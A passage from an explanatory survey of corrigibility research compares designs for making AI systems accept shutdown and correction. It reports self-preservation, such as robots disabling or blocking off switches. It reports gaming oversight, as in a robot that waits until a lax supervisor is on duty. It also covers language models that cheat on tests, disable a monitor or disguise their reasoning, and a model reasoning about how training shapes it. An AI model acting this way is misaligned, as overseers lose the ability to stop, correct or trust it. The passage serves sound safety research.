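Giving her more information can make the assistant ask less often. Consider a variant with three versions of the operating system. If she knows only the first digit of the version number, the best policy is for the assistant to always ask, which gives an average payoff of 1. If she knows the full number, the best average payoff rises to 4/3, but the assistant now runs one of its two types of code without asking.

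Another remedy is to let the assistant describe what it knows. If it can describe everything, it can always defer without loss. But the paper also proves that a limited ability to communicate can make an assistant defer less than it would if it couldn't communicate at all.

The warehouse robot can illustrate this. Suppose it finds a stack that is red, blue or plain, while the operator, who can't see the stack, knows which of four customers is coming tomorrow. All twelve combinations are equally likely, and crushing the stack is worth:

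| Customer | Red stack | Blue stack | Plain stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | +5 | −10 | −2 |
| Second | −10 | +5 | −2 |
| Third | −10 | −10 | +3 |
| Fourth | +10 | +10 | +10 |

The best policy depends on how many different signals the robot can send when it asks permission:

| Signals available | Best policy for the robot | Average value | How often it asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | Ask about every stack | 2.5 | Always |
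| Two | Use one signal for red and one for blue, and crush plain stacks without asking | 3.25 | Two-thirds of the time |
| Three | Report the colour and ask about every stack | 3.58 | Always |

With only one signal, the operator can't tell the colours apart, so she approves only when the fourth customer is coming. A second signal helps because it lets her distinguish red from blue. If the robot also used the blue signal to ask about plain stacks, she couldn't tell blue from plain, and the average would fall to 3.17. The robot does better by crushing plain stacks without asking her, although that is a mistake for two of the four customers.

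In each of these examples, the person is better off on average because the assistant doesn't always ask. The paper still considers this behavior a failure because the payoffs in a model may not capture everything she cares about. Suppose that running the 1.0 code on version 2.0 also wiped her photographs, so that the −1 should have been −100. The assistant would still run it without asking, and she would have no chance to object.

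### Learning elsewhere and then deciding

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that a robot might disable the switch, learn about the operator's wishes from another source, and then decide for itself. The crate example can show when a robot would do this. Suppose the operator gives the wrong answer 5% of the time, and the robot can also consult an inventory that is wrong only 1% of the time.

| Policy | Expected value |
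|---|---|
| Ask the operator and do as she says | 6.35 |
| Consult the inventory, then let the operator overrule a decision to crush | 6.58 |
| Consult the inventory, disable the switch, then decide | 6.87 |

If the inventory lists the crates as worthless, there is less than a 0.5% chance that the operator is saving them. She is much more likely to stop the robot by mistake than to catch an error, so the robot does best if she can't stop it. If she were perfectly rational, it would still keep its off switch.

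The problem of fully updated deference extends this to an AI that can learn nearly everything about what people want. Imagine an AI that has three hypotheses about human wishes and believes that people know which is right. Its estimates of its options might look like this:

| Option | Value by the AI's estimate |
|---|---|
| Act now on a compromise between the three | 4 |
| Accept shutdown and let people pursue their own goals | 6 |
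| Keep running, find out which hypothesis is right, then act on it | 9 |

The AI would accept shutdown if it had only the first two options, but the third gives it a reason to refuse. Once it has learned all it can, it has no further use for human guidance, and if it can foresee that point, it has a reason to avoid being shut down before then. Such an AI fits Thorstad's description of the agents in Thornley's theorem, which prevent shutdown because they think they can do more good while running.

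Making the AI's uncertainty permanent doesn't solve the problem. If the AI believes it can learn nothing from people's behaviour, it can't treat a stop as evidence, so it has no reason to defer. If instead people's behaviour is consistent with all three hypotheses and produces fairly good results under each, a capable AI could probably find something that would do even better under all three.

Defenders of the uncertainty approach reply that this may not be a failure. If people's real wishes are among the three hypotheses and the AI can identify them, then the AI is right that shutting it down would leave them worse off. If it is wrong, the cause must be a bad prior or some other error, such as a bug, and bugs threaten almost every approach to safety. On this view, the problem of fully updated deference combines a prior that rules out the truth with the competitive disadvantage of building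 AIs with accurate beliefs when it is easier to build ones that simply get things done.

Critics answer that uncertainty alone doesn't make an AI accept correction once it has seen all the evidence, so somebody still has to design a learning procedure that eventually reaches the right answer. Many researchers want AIs to accept shutdown because they doubt anyone can design such a procedure, and they see an off switch as a way to avoid relying on one. Uncertainty could still be useful if AIs remain far from having seen all the evidence, or if research on human judgement improves fast enough to keep up with them.

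The two sides mostly agree about how such an AI would behave, but disagree about whether it is fair to set aside the possibility of a bad prior. It may be reasonable to treat that as a separate problem when designing a learning system, but not when designing an emergency stop, because handling a bad prior is one of the stop's main purposes.

### Learning to be stopped less

Counting each stop as a loss, as Luo and colleagues do, creates a different problem. A robot that makes mistakes only when nobody is looking scores 0, the same as a robot that never makes a mistake.

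A reward for the task can make hiding the better strategy. Suppose the warehouse robot gains 1 point for each stack it crushes and loses 1 for each stop. The operator stops it 95% of the time, but her lunchtime replacement stops it only 10% of the time.

- Crushing a stack while she watches is worth 0.05 − 0.95 = −0.9.
- Leaving the stack alone is worth 0.
- Crushing it at lunchtime is worth 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8.

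The robot learns to wait for lunch. From the operator's point of view, it has stopped crushing crates and no longer needs much attention.

Soares and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If an agent values being shut down too little, it will accept a loss in its normal work to make a shutdown less likely. Their formula gives the threshold for the robot that could spend 2 points blocking its button, which would reduce its expected score from 40 to 38 and the chance of a press from 10% to 1%. The robot blocks the button if shutdown is worth less than

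38 − (0.9 × 2) / 0.09 = 18 points.

They also note that some actions that fit this description are harmless. An agent might put extra effort into making sure a program it wrote obeys shutdown commands, which might reassure people and lead them to press the button less often. The formula treats this effort the same as sabotage, since both lose some points and make a press less likely.

Clark distinguishes earning trust from capturing overseers by how the agent reduces the chance of a stop. The agent earns trust if people can see what it is doing and are still able to stop it, but choose not to. It captures its overseers if it gets the same result by making their information worse, limiting their options or making it harder for them to coordinate. Clark compares this with employees and companies, who almost never try to abolish the people who oversee them but do make themselves indispensable,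 lobby and withhold information. The distinction becomes harder to apply as agents become more capable, because people can't give informed trust to work they can't evaluate.

Treating stops as evidence would help here. An agent that expects people to catch its mistakes has a reason to keep them well informed, but that reason weakens if the agent trusts their judgement less.

### What changes if the stop is uninformative

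If an agent's willingness to stop doesn't depend on what the stop command means, reinterpreting the command can't give it a reason to keep running. Benavoli and colleagues describe this kind of shutdown command as an emergency stop whose utility doesn't depend on the task. The table assumes an agent with a working indifference design.

| Reason to disobey | Does an uninformative stop remove it? | What can still go wrong |
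|---|---|---|
| The prior or reward function is wrong | Yes | The agent has the same error when it restarts |
| The overseer makes mistakes | Yes | It obeys her mistaken stops too, and the toddler's |
| Her signals may be misleading | Yes | It halts on false alarms |
| It knows something that she doesn't | Yes, once she gives the command | It may act before she knows there is anything to stop |
| It has learned all it can about her wishes | Yes | It may have learned the wrong thing |
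| Each stop counts as a loss | Yes, if the compensation is right | It may avoid stops as a side effect of something else |

An uninformative stop can keep an agent from resisting the switch, but it can't make the agent ask before acting, a disadvantage the fourth row doesn't show. In the off-switch game, the robot announces its plan and waits because it can learn from the operator's answer. A robot that can learn nothing from her answer has no reason to wait, so it will crush the crates unless she notices in time.

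The last row is a problem for indifference designs themselves. Carey considers a robot that is hard-coded to shut down on command but can avoid situations where people can give the command. A large reward for shutting down makes the robot shut down even when it is working properly, so it never does anything useful. Carey then tries a simple form of indifference, in which the robot earns as much for shutting down as it would have expected to earn by carrying on. This works if the robot would lose even a little reward by avoiding the button. But if it can gain even slightly by avoiding the button, for instance by using the button's parts for something else, it will avoid it.

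The compensation designed by Soares and colleagues has the same weakness. Their robot leaves the button alone when blocking it would reduce the robot's score from 40 to 38. If reusing the wiring raised the score to 40.5, the robot would block the button even though it has no preference about being stopped.

Carey also considers adjusting the reward so that the robot is indifferent between avoiding the button and shutting down. The robot's choice is then often undefined. It could break ties by deferring to the human, but ties would arise whenever its actions could affect the chance of a shutdown, and deferring every time would leave it very little autonomy.

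## Designs that obey first and learn separately

A robot that stops on command but learns nothing from the stop will restart with the same fault, unless it learns about the fault some other way. Stopping and teaching are already separate jobs when people supervise robots. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) distinguishes four human roles: taking control to prevent harm, providing corrective actions for the robot to learn from, auditing episodes to determine how they went, and approving changes. A stop button only has to serve the first role, preventing harm.

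There are at least four ways to arrange for the learning:

| Arrangement | Why the robot halts | What learns from the stop |
|---|---|---|
| Goal replacement | It gains nothing by resisting | The developers, who read the record and change the goal |
| Trained blocker | A second program vetoes its actions | The second program |
| Ranked objectives | Obeying outranks every task | The robot, in the objectives ranked below obedience |
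| Constrained optimisation | It may not consider disobedient plans | The robot, in whatever it maximises within the limits |

### Developers replace the goal

The simplest arrangement leaves the learning to people. The operator stops the robot at the crates. The next morning an engineer reads the log, asks her what was wrong, finds that the robot's goal gives no value to stored things, and rewrites the goal. The operator can explain what the button press alone didn't, and one rewrite can fix every copy of the robot. But until then the robot has to stay off or somebody has to keep watching it, and how well the fix works depends on how accurately the engineer diagnosed the problem.

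An agent that is indifferent to being stopped may still have a reason to resist having its goal changed. Suppose the warehouse robot expects to score 40 points tomorrow with its current goal. With the new goal, it would spend part of the day working around the crates and would score only 30 by the standard of its current goal. The robot judges the change by its current goal, so it expects to lose 10 points and has a reason to keep the crushed crates out of the log.

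Designers could extend the compensation described earlier and give the robot 10 points whenever its goal changes. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, credits Koen Holtman with a version of this, but objects that it runs into trouble when the agent's model of the world includes the agent itself. Hudson's alternative changes what the agent receives reward for:

1. Let the agent refuse updates at no cost. Every action now comes in two versions, one that refuses any update arriving in the meantime and one that accepts it.
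2. For each action, estimate how much reward the original goal would expect if the agent took that action and refused updates.
3. Pay the agent that estimate as soon as it chooses the action, whichever version it chose.
4. Add a small bonus, δ, if it chose the version that accepts updates.

In symbols, the new reward is

R_C(s, a, i) = Q(s, a, refuse) + δ × [i = accept],

where Q is the expected reward under the original goal. The agent cares only about the immediate payment and gives no weight to later ones.

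The earlier example of the shutdown button shows how this works, since Hudson treats a shutdown as one kind of goal update. Leaving the button alone was worth 40 points if nobody pressed it and blocking it was worth 38, while the chances of a press were 10% and 1%. With a bonus of 1 point, the options compare as follows:

| Option | Original goal | Transformed goal |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the button alone and refuse shutdown | 40 | 40 |
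| Leave the button alone and accept shutdown | 36.1 | 41 |
| Block the button and refuse shutdown | 38 | 38 |
| Block the button and accept shutdown | 37.63 | 39 |

The design lets the robot refuse a shutdown command so that it has no reason to block one. A robot that can ignore a press won't give up 2 points to prevent it. The bonus then removes the robot's reason to refuse.

Hudson proves that the transformed agent accepts updates and, until the first one arrives, performs as well on the original goal as before. The proof covers nearly any goal that doesn't directly include its own survival. It assumes that the world responds to an action the same way whatever goal the agent has. Because the agent receives its reward before the action has any consequences, it can't gain by tampering with its goal or with whoever evaluates it.

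The design shares a weakness with the indifferent agents of the previous section. If reusing the button's wiring raised the robot's score to 40.5, the robot would block the button and accept shutdown, because that would score 41.5. Hudson notes that the transformation doesn't discourage actions that prevent updates without lowering the score, and recommends making disruption of the update channel lower the score at least slightly.

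### Tests of agents that accept new goals

Hudson first tested the idea in a small grid world. An agent had to cross two tiles to reach its target, and each tile shut it down 90% of the time. Only one tile was an official shutdown channel, but the agent could disable each with a button. It was supposed to disable the unofficial tile and accept shutdown from the official one. Transformed agents accepted the official shutdown in 89% of 64 training runs, while the other designs did so in fewer than 10%.

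One of those other designs tried to make obedience unconditional in the obvious manner, by leaving the agent unable to refuse an official shutdown. In 62.5% of runs, the agent went out of its way to disable the official tile.

A second test involved a real change of goal. An agent initially picked every kind of fruit, but picking an unripe fruit under supervision usually triggered an update to a goal of picking only ripe ones. The transformed agent accepted the new goal in 98% of cases, compared with 5% for an ordinary agent. Like the robot that waits until lunchtime to crush crates, the agent that couldn't refuse updates learned to avoid them, picking an average of 5.15 unripe fruits where it was unsupervised and 0.33 where it was supervised.

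A large reward for accepting updates worked almost as well as the transformation, but agents trained that way often ignored ripe fruit next to them and went looking for supervised fruit so they could get the update.

Hudson also described the transformed goal in prompts to three language models. The models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating. The prompt warned that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it detected an intention to cheat. In these two conditions, the models could switch the monitor off.

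| | Goal of passing the tests | Transformed version of that goal |
|---|---|---|
| Cheated | 87.0% | 92.2% |
| Disabled the monitor | 73.4% | 1.0% |
| Tried to disguise their reasoning | 17.3% | 0.1% |

The models cheated about as often with either goal. This is the intended result, because the transformation only keeps a bad goal open to correction and doesn't improve it. The experiment shows that models can follow a description of a goal transformed this way. Hudson leaves to later work the question of whether training would reliably instil one.

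Developers can learn only from the record, and a capable system might shape it. Højmark and Newman (2026), of the safety lab Apollo Research, describe something close to this in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*. In transcripts of routine tests, they noticed that the language model GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned about how its actions would affect future models. For example, it considered that a bad action now might be reinforced and become more likely later. Nobody had prompted this reasoning, and the test environments didn't mention training.

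GLM-5.3 appeared to treat the goals it was protecting as the ones its developers wanted. But Højmark and Newman point out that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well during training, so that its goals aren't changed and it can pursue them afterwards. Their best guess is that the habit grew out of reasoning about how to earn reward.

In theory, an agent with Hudson's transformed goal has no motive to do this, since later changes to its goal don't affect its reward. But developers would have to check that training had produced such an agent, and a model that reasons about its own training could mislead them.

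### A second program learns the vetoes

Developers can also train a separate program to do the operator's job. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, did this for agents learning three Atari games, and called the program a blocker. They picked an event in each game to count as a catastrophe:

- In Pong, the agent's paddle goes near the bottom of the screen.
- In Space Invaders, the agent shoots its own defensive barriers.
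- In Road Runner, the agent loses a life on the first level, usually because the Coyote catches it.

For the first four and a half hours, a person watched every frame of a slowed-down game. When the agent was about to cause a catastrophe, the person substituted a safe action and gave the agent a penalty. The researchers recorded each situation, the action the agent proposed, and whether the person blocked it. They trained an image-recognition network to predict the person's decisions, and the network then replaced the person for 12 to 24 hours at normal speed.

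In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents caused no catastrophes and still played well. The Pong blocker worked on other agents without retraining, including one that had learned to seek out the forbidden zone. In Road Runner, oversight cut the death rate from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001 but did not eliminate deaths.

Keeping the lesson in a separate program can protect it from being forgotten. Saunders and colleagues compared their method with agents that received the penalty but were never blocked, and those agents never completely stopped causing catastrophes. In Pong, this happened because the agents forgot. An agent that had mastered the game rarely entered the forbidden zone, so it got few reminders of the penalty, and its probability of trying the forbidden action drifted between one in a billion and 0.3. A blocker that has finished training doesn't forget in this way.

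The blocker is reliable only in situations like those it was trained on. An early Road Runner blocker worked well for 16 million frames. In that game, an agent that dies at the right moment gets to replay part of the first level, which earns it more points than struggling through the second. The blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, so the agent found another. It ran along the top edge of the screen to the corner and waited there for the Coyote, in a position that presumably looked unlike anything in the blocker's training data. The agent's search for reward was, in effect, also a search for situations the blocker handled badly. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the training labels, and the retrained blocker reduced the death rate by a factor of 20.

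The human labour can also get out of hand. Saunders and colleagues estimate it as

time = seconds per frame × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed.

For Pong, this was 0.8 × 166 × 120 ≈ 16,000 seconds, or a little over four hours. If the agent had already learned to avoid the forbidden zone in a similar game, it would have attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 frames, and collecting the same 120 examples would have taken about 110 days. The better an agent already behaves, the longer it takes to train a blocker for it. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game with many rooms and ledges to fall off, the estimate is at least a year of watching.

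In the crate example, a blocker that perfectly reproduced the operator's vetoes would reduce the loss over 100 rounds from 147.5 to 50, if each stop still lost 0.5. The robot that learned from its first stop lost only 1.55. The blocked robot loses more because it keeps going to every stack. The penalty in the Atari experiments was meant to discourage such attempts, but it also makes the agent learn from the stop. Designers who want to leave the agent's own goal unchanged would have to drop the penalty and accept the attempts.

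Researchers have since given the second program more to do. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), an intervention agent decides when to step in, what to do instead and when to hand back control. It learns alongside the robot it oversees, and a person can still take over from both.

Saunders and colleagues suggested letting the human rest until the agent gets near something dangerous or new. A later system, ThriftyDAgger, similarly asks for help when a situation is unfamiliar or looks risky, with thresholds based on how many interventions people can provide. But *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* notes that neither learned requests for help nor the operator's own judgement has been shown to catch every unsafe state. It also warns that total oversight can increase even as takeovers decrease, because people then spend their time on audits, approvals and maintaining the automatic checker.

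In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) freeze the original agent and train a thin layer around it. At each step the layer chooses to act or ask, while the overseer chooses to trust or check. In one test, the researchers added lava to the agent's usual route after its training. The simulated overseer had no information about the task and could only pick a random action that avoided the lava. The layer learned to ask near the lava, the overseer learned to check there, and the agent reached its goal without touching the lava.

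This allocates attention efficiently, but obedience is conditional because the overseer can replace an action or shut the agent down only when the layer asks. Overman and Bayati set it up this way to study what makes an agent defer when nobody can force it to. A designer who wanted unconditional obedience would need to add a stop that also works when the layer doesn't ask.

### Obedience ranks above the task

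A single agent can also do both jobs if its designers rank them. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an agent five objectives, in this order:

1. Wait for the overseer's decision instead of acting or switching off.
2. Keep the off switch working.
3. Say only true things.
4. Avoid side effects that close off options.
5. Do the task.

The agent adds up its scores on all five objectives, with weights large enough that no gain on a lower objective can make up for failing to wait. In the crate example, the task score ranges from −20 to +20. If side effects are all or nothing, the weights 84, 43, 42, 41 and 1 meet the paper's conditions. Waiting scores +1 on the first objective and crushing at once scores −1, so crushing at once loses 2 × 84 = 168. It could gain at most 84 + 41 + 40 = 165 on truthfulness, side effects and the task together.

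So the robot waits whatever it believes about the crates, even if its prior is bad or it thinks the operator is usually wrong. The ranking also lets designers build learning into the fifth objective. After a stop, the robot could update its beliefs about the crates, as in the off-switch game, and use them to decide what to propose next. The stop would then carry evidence, but the robot's obedience wouldn't depend on that evidence.

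Unlike an indifferent agent, this one also asks before it acts, because asking is its top priority. In the earlier example of the assistant with code for deleting files, it would ask about both kinds of code and accept an average payoff of 1 instead of 1.75. The person could always say no, but she would have to answer every time.

The guarantee weakens if the agent has to learn its objectives. The paper proves that the probability of a failure is at most

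(1/Δ₁ + 1/Δ₂ + 1/Δ₃) × (planning error + 4 × model error),

where the Δs are the margins by which the weights meet the conditions. With the weights above, the margins are 3, 3 and 1. If the agent plans perfectly but its total score can be off by 0.01, the bound is about 6.7%. That is a strict standard for accuracy, because misjudging the deference score by a single percentage point shifts the total by 0.84.

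The paper also shows that an agent can satisfy the usual requirements for accepting shutdown and still do more harm than good. The paper's own design is beneficial only if the overseer is vigilant and shutting down does no harm on average.

The ranking also fits awkwardly with replacing the agent's goals. The fourth objective penalises side effects, including any change to the agent's own values, even one it causes by influencing people. A rewrite that engineers would have made anyway shouldn't count against the agent, but one they make because of something it reported might. The truthfulness objective forbids lying about the crushed crates, but an agent that says nothing also meets the definition of truthful, so it may do best to keep quiet.

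The weights grow quickly if mild side effects matter too. If the robot should give up any amount of task value to avoid a side effect only a hundredth as large, the fourth weight must exceed 4,000, and the weights above it must rise too. Benavoli and colleagues avoid choosing such numbers by giving the shutdown instruction absolute priority, so that no number of boxes carried can outweigh one disobeyed stop, as enough boxes would with ordinary utilities. The robot learns people's preferences about its tasks subject to that rule. They suggest ranking a developer's standing instructions above a user's requests in the same way.

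Giving stop commands absolute priority causes trouble if that priority extends to small changes in the probability of hearing one. A robot that could raise its chance of hearing a stop command from 99.99% to 99.991% by standing next to the operator all day would do that instead of carrying boxes. A rule that applies only once the command has arrived avoids this. But designers who also want the robot to keep the switch working would have to specify how reliable the switch must be.

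### Obedience limits which plans the agent may choose

Carey and Everitt propose constrained optimisation, in which the agent maximises some reward R but may choose only plans that satisfy the three conditions of shutdown instructability: it obeys every request, keeps the overseer vigilant and can always be shut down without harm. The warehouse robot might compare these plans:

| Plan | Reward R | Condition it breaks |
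|---|---|---|
| Disconnect the stop receiver and crush the crates | 13 | Obedience |
| Crush the crates while the operator is away | 12 | Vigilance |
| Lean a heavy shelf against its own back, then crush them | 11 | Caution |
| Announce the plan and crush them unless she objects | 10 | None |
| Do nothing | 0 | None |

It chooses the fourth. R can be any reward function, including one the robot revises as it learns, because the limits apply whatever R is. If any plan meets the limits, the method will find one, and that plan is shutdown instructable by definition. If no plan meets them, the method returns nothing, whereas an agent with weighted objectives would still pick the least bad option.

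Two of the three limits, vigilance and caution, depend on what continuing or stopping would be worth to the overseer, so the robot cannot check either without her true utility function. Carey and Everitt acknowledge that a designer who had that function could simply build an agent to maximise it. Any error in the function would also carry over into the algorithm.

Suppose the robot wrongly believes that old crates are always worthless. It then concludes that the operator never needs to stop it from crushing them, so she counts as vigilant even when she is asleep, and the robot will choose to crush the crates while she sleeps. Only the obedience condition still works despite the mistake, because the robot halts if she wakes up and presses the button.

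Obedience can be defined without reference to anyone's values, but it still requires a definition of shutdown. Cutting the power is enough for a toaster, but it could be dangerous for a system that runs an electricity network and ineffective for one that has handed its work to other agents. Carey and Everitt say that shutdown should ideally mean the agent stops influencing the world and returns control responsibly.

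Carey and Everitt also list methods that might approximate the other two conditions without full knowledge of human values. AI advisers could debate the merits of a plan, the agent could learn to explain the plan's consequences, and tools that examine the agent's internal workings could help detect lies. For caution, designers could penalise large or irreversible effects. But they expect some existing methods to fall short of the constant vigilance that their proof requires.

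### How much a system must know about people

In these designs, how much the system has to represent about its overseer depends on what it is supposed to learn.

| Lesson | What the system must represent | What it does at the crates |
|---|---|---|
| Halt now | The stop signal | Stops |
| Don't repeat the error | Which situations led to stops | Leaves similar stacks alone |
| Apply the lesson elsewhere | What the operator wants | Leaves the filing cabinets alone too |
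| Know why she pressed | What she wants and what she believed | Realises that she thought empty crates were full |

A robot can halt without a model of people, although it may have to check who sent the signal. To avoid repeating a stopped action, it needs only a record of past stops, like the one the Atari blockers learned from. Such a record gives it little information about what to do instead. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) gives the example of a simulated lander whose supervisor stopped it only for descending too fast near the ground. The method of Luo and colleagues, which learns only to avoid stops, taught the lander to stay away from the ground altogether.

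If the supervisor stopped every action except the best one, a system could learn the whole task by avoiding stops. Most supervisors stop far fewer actions, so many useless policies also avoid every stop. Pronovost and colleagues fix this by also penalising the new policy for straying from the old one. For example, a warehouse robot that was stopped for carrying crates might park in a corner if it learned only to avoid stops. If it also stayed close to its old habits, it would keep carrying boxes and give up only the crates. This method needs no model of anyone's wishes, but it needs an old policy that was already partly right.

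To apply the lesson to filing cabinets, the robot has to infer what the operator cares about. The Road Runner blocker had learned only which screens led to a veto, not what the human cared about. A rule as simple as "don't let the Coyote catch you" would also have covered the corner of the screen. Saunders and colleagues suggest attaching explanations of why each action was catastrophic, which could make the blocker more robust but would take more of people's time.

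To understand why an operator pressed the stop button, a robot may need to model her beliefs as well as her wishes. Suppose she pressed it to protect crates that she thinks are full but are actually empty. A robot that models only her wishes will conclude that she values empty crates. One that also models her beliefs can open a lid and show her that she is mistaken. But the same model would also let it predict that she will stay mistaken if it keeps the lid shut.

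This is partly why Ramana Kumar and Scott Garrabrant argued in 2019 that safety researchers should pay more attention to designs that keep human models out of advanced AI systems. A system that can predict what people will approve of can produce work that looks good to them whether or not it is good, so their inspection is no longer an independent check. It is also better placed to manipulate them. Goal replacement does well by that standard, because the robot only needs to halt and can leave understanding people to the engineers. Constrained optimisation does badly, because the robot has to predict whether its overseer will notice a problem.

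One objection is that a record of stops is already a crude model of a human. Saunders and colleagues call their blockers "human imitators". Even a crude model can be enough to cause harm. The robot that waited for lunchtime needed only a record showing that one operator stopped it 95% of the time and her replacement 10%.

The objection seems right, but it matters where the record is kept. If it is in the planner of an agent that gains by crushing crates, the agent can use those two percentages to work out when to act to avoid supervision. A blocker with the same record can't use it that way, because it can only veto the robot's actions, not choose them. The separation isn't complete, though, since the Road Runner agent never saw its blocker's training data and still found the gap by trial and error.

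It is probably too late to keep language models from learning to model people, since people wrote most of the text these models learn from. Developers can still choose whether to train a model on records of its own shutdowns.
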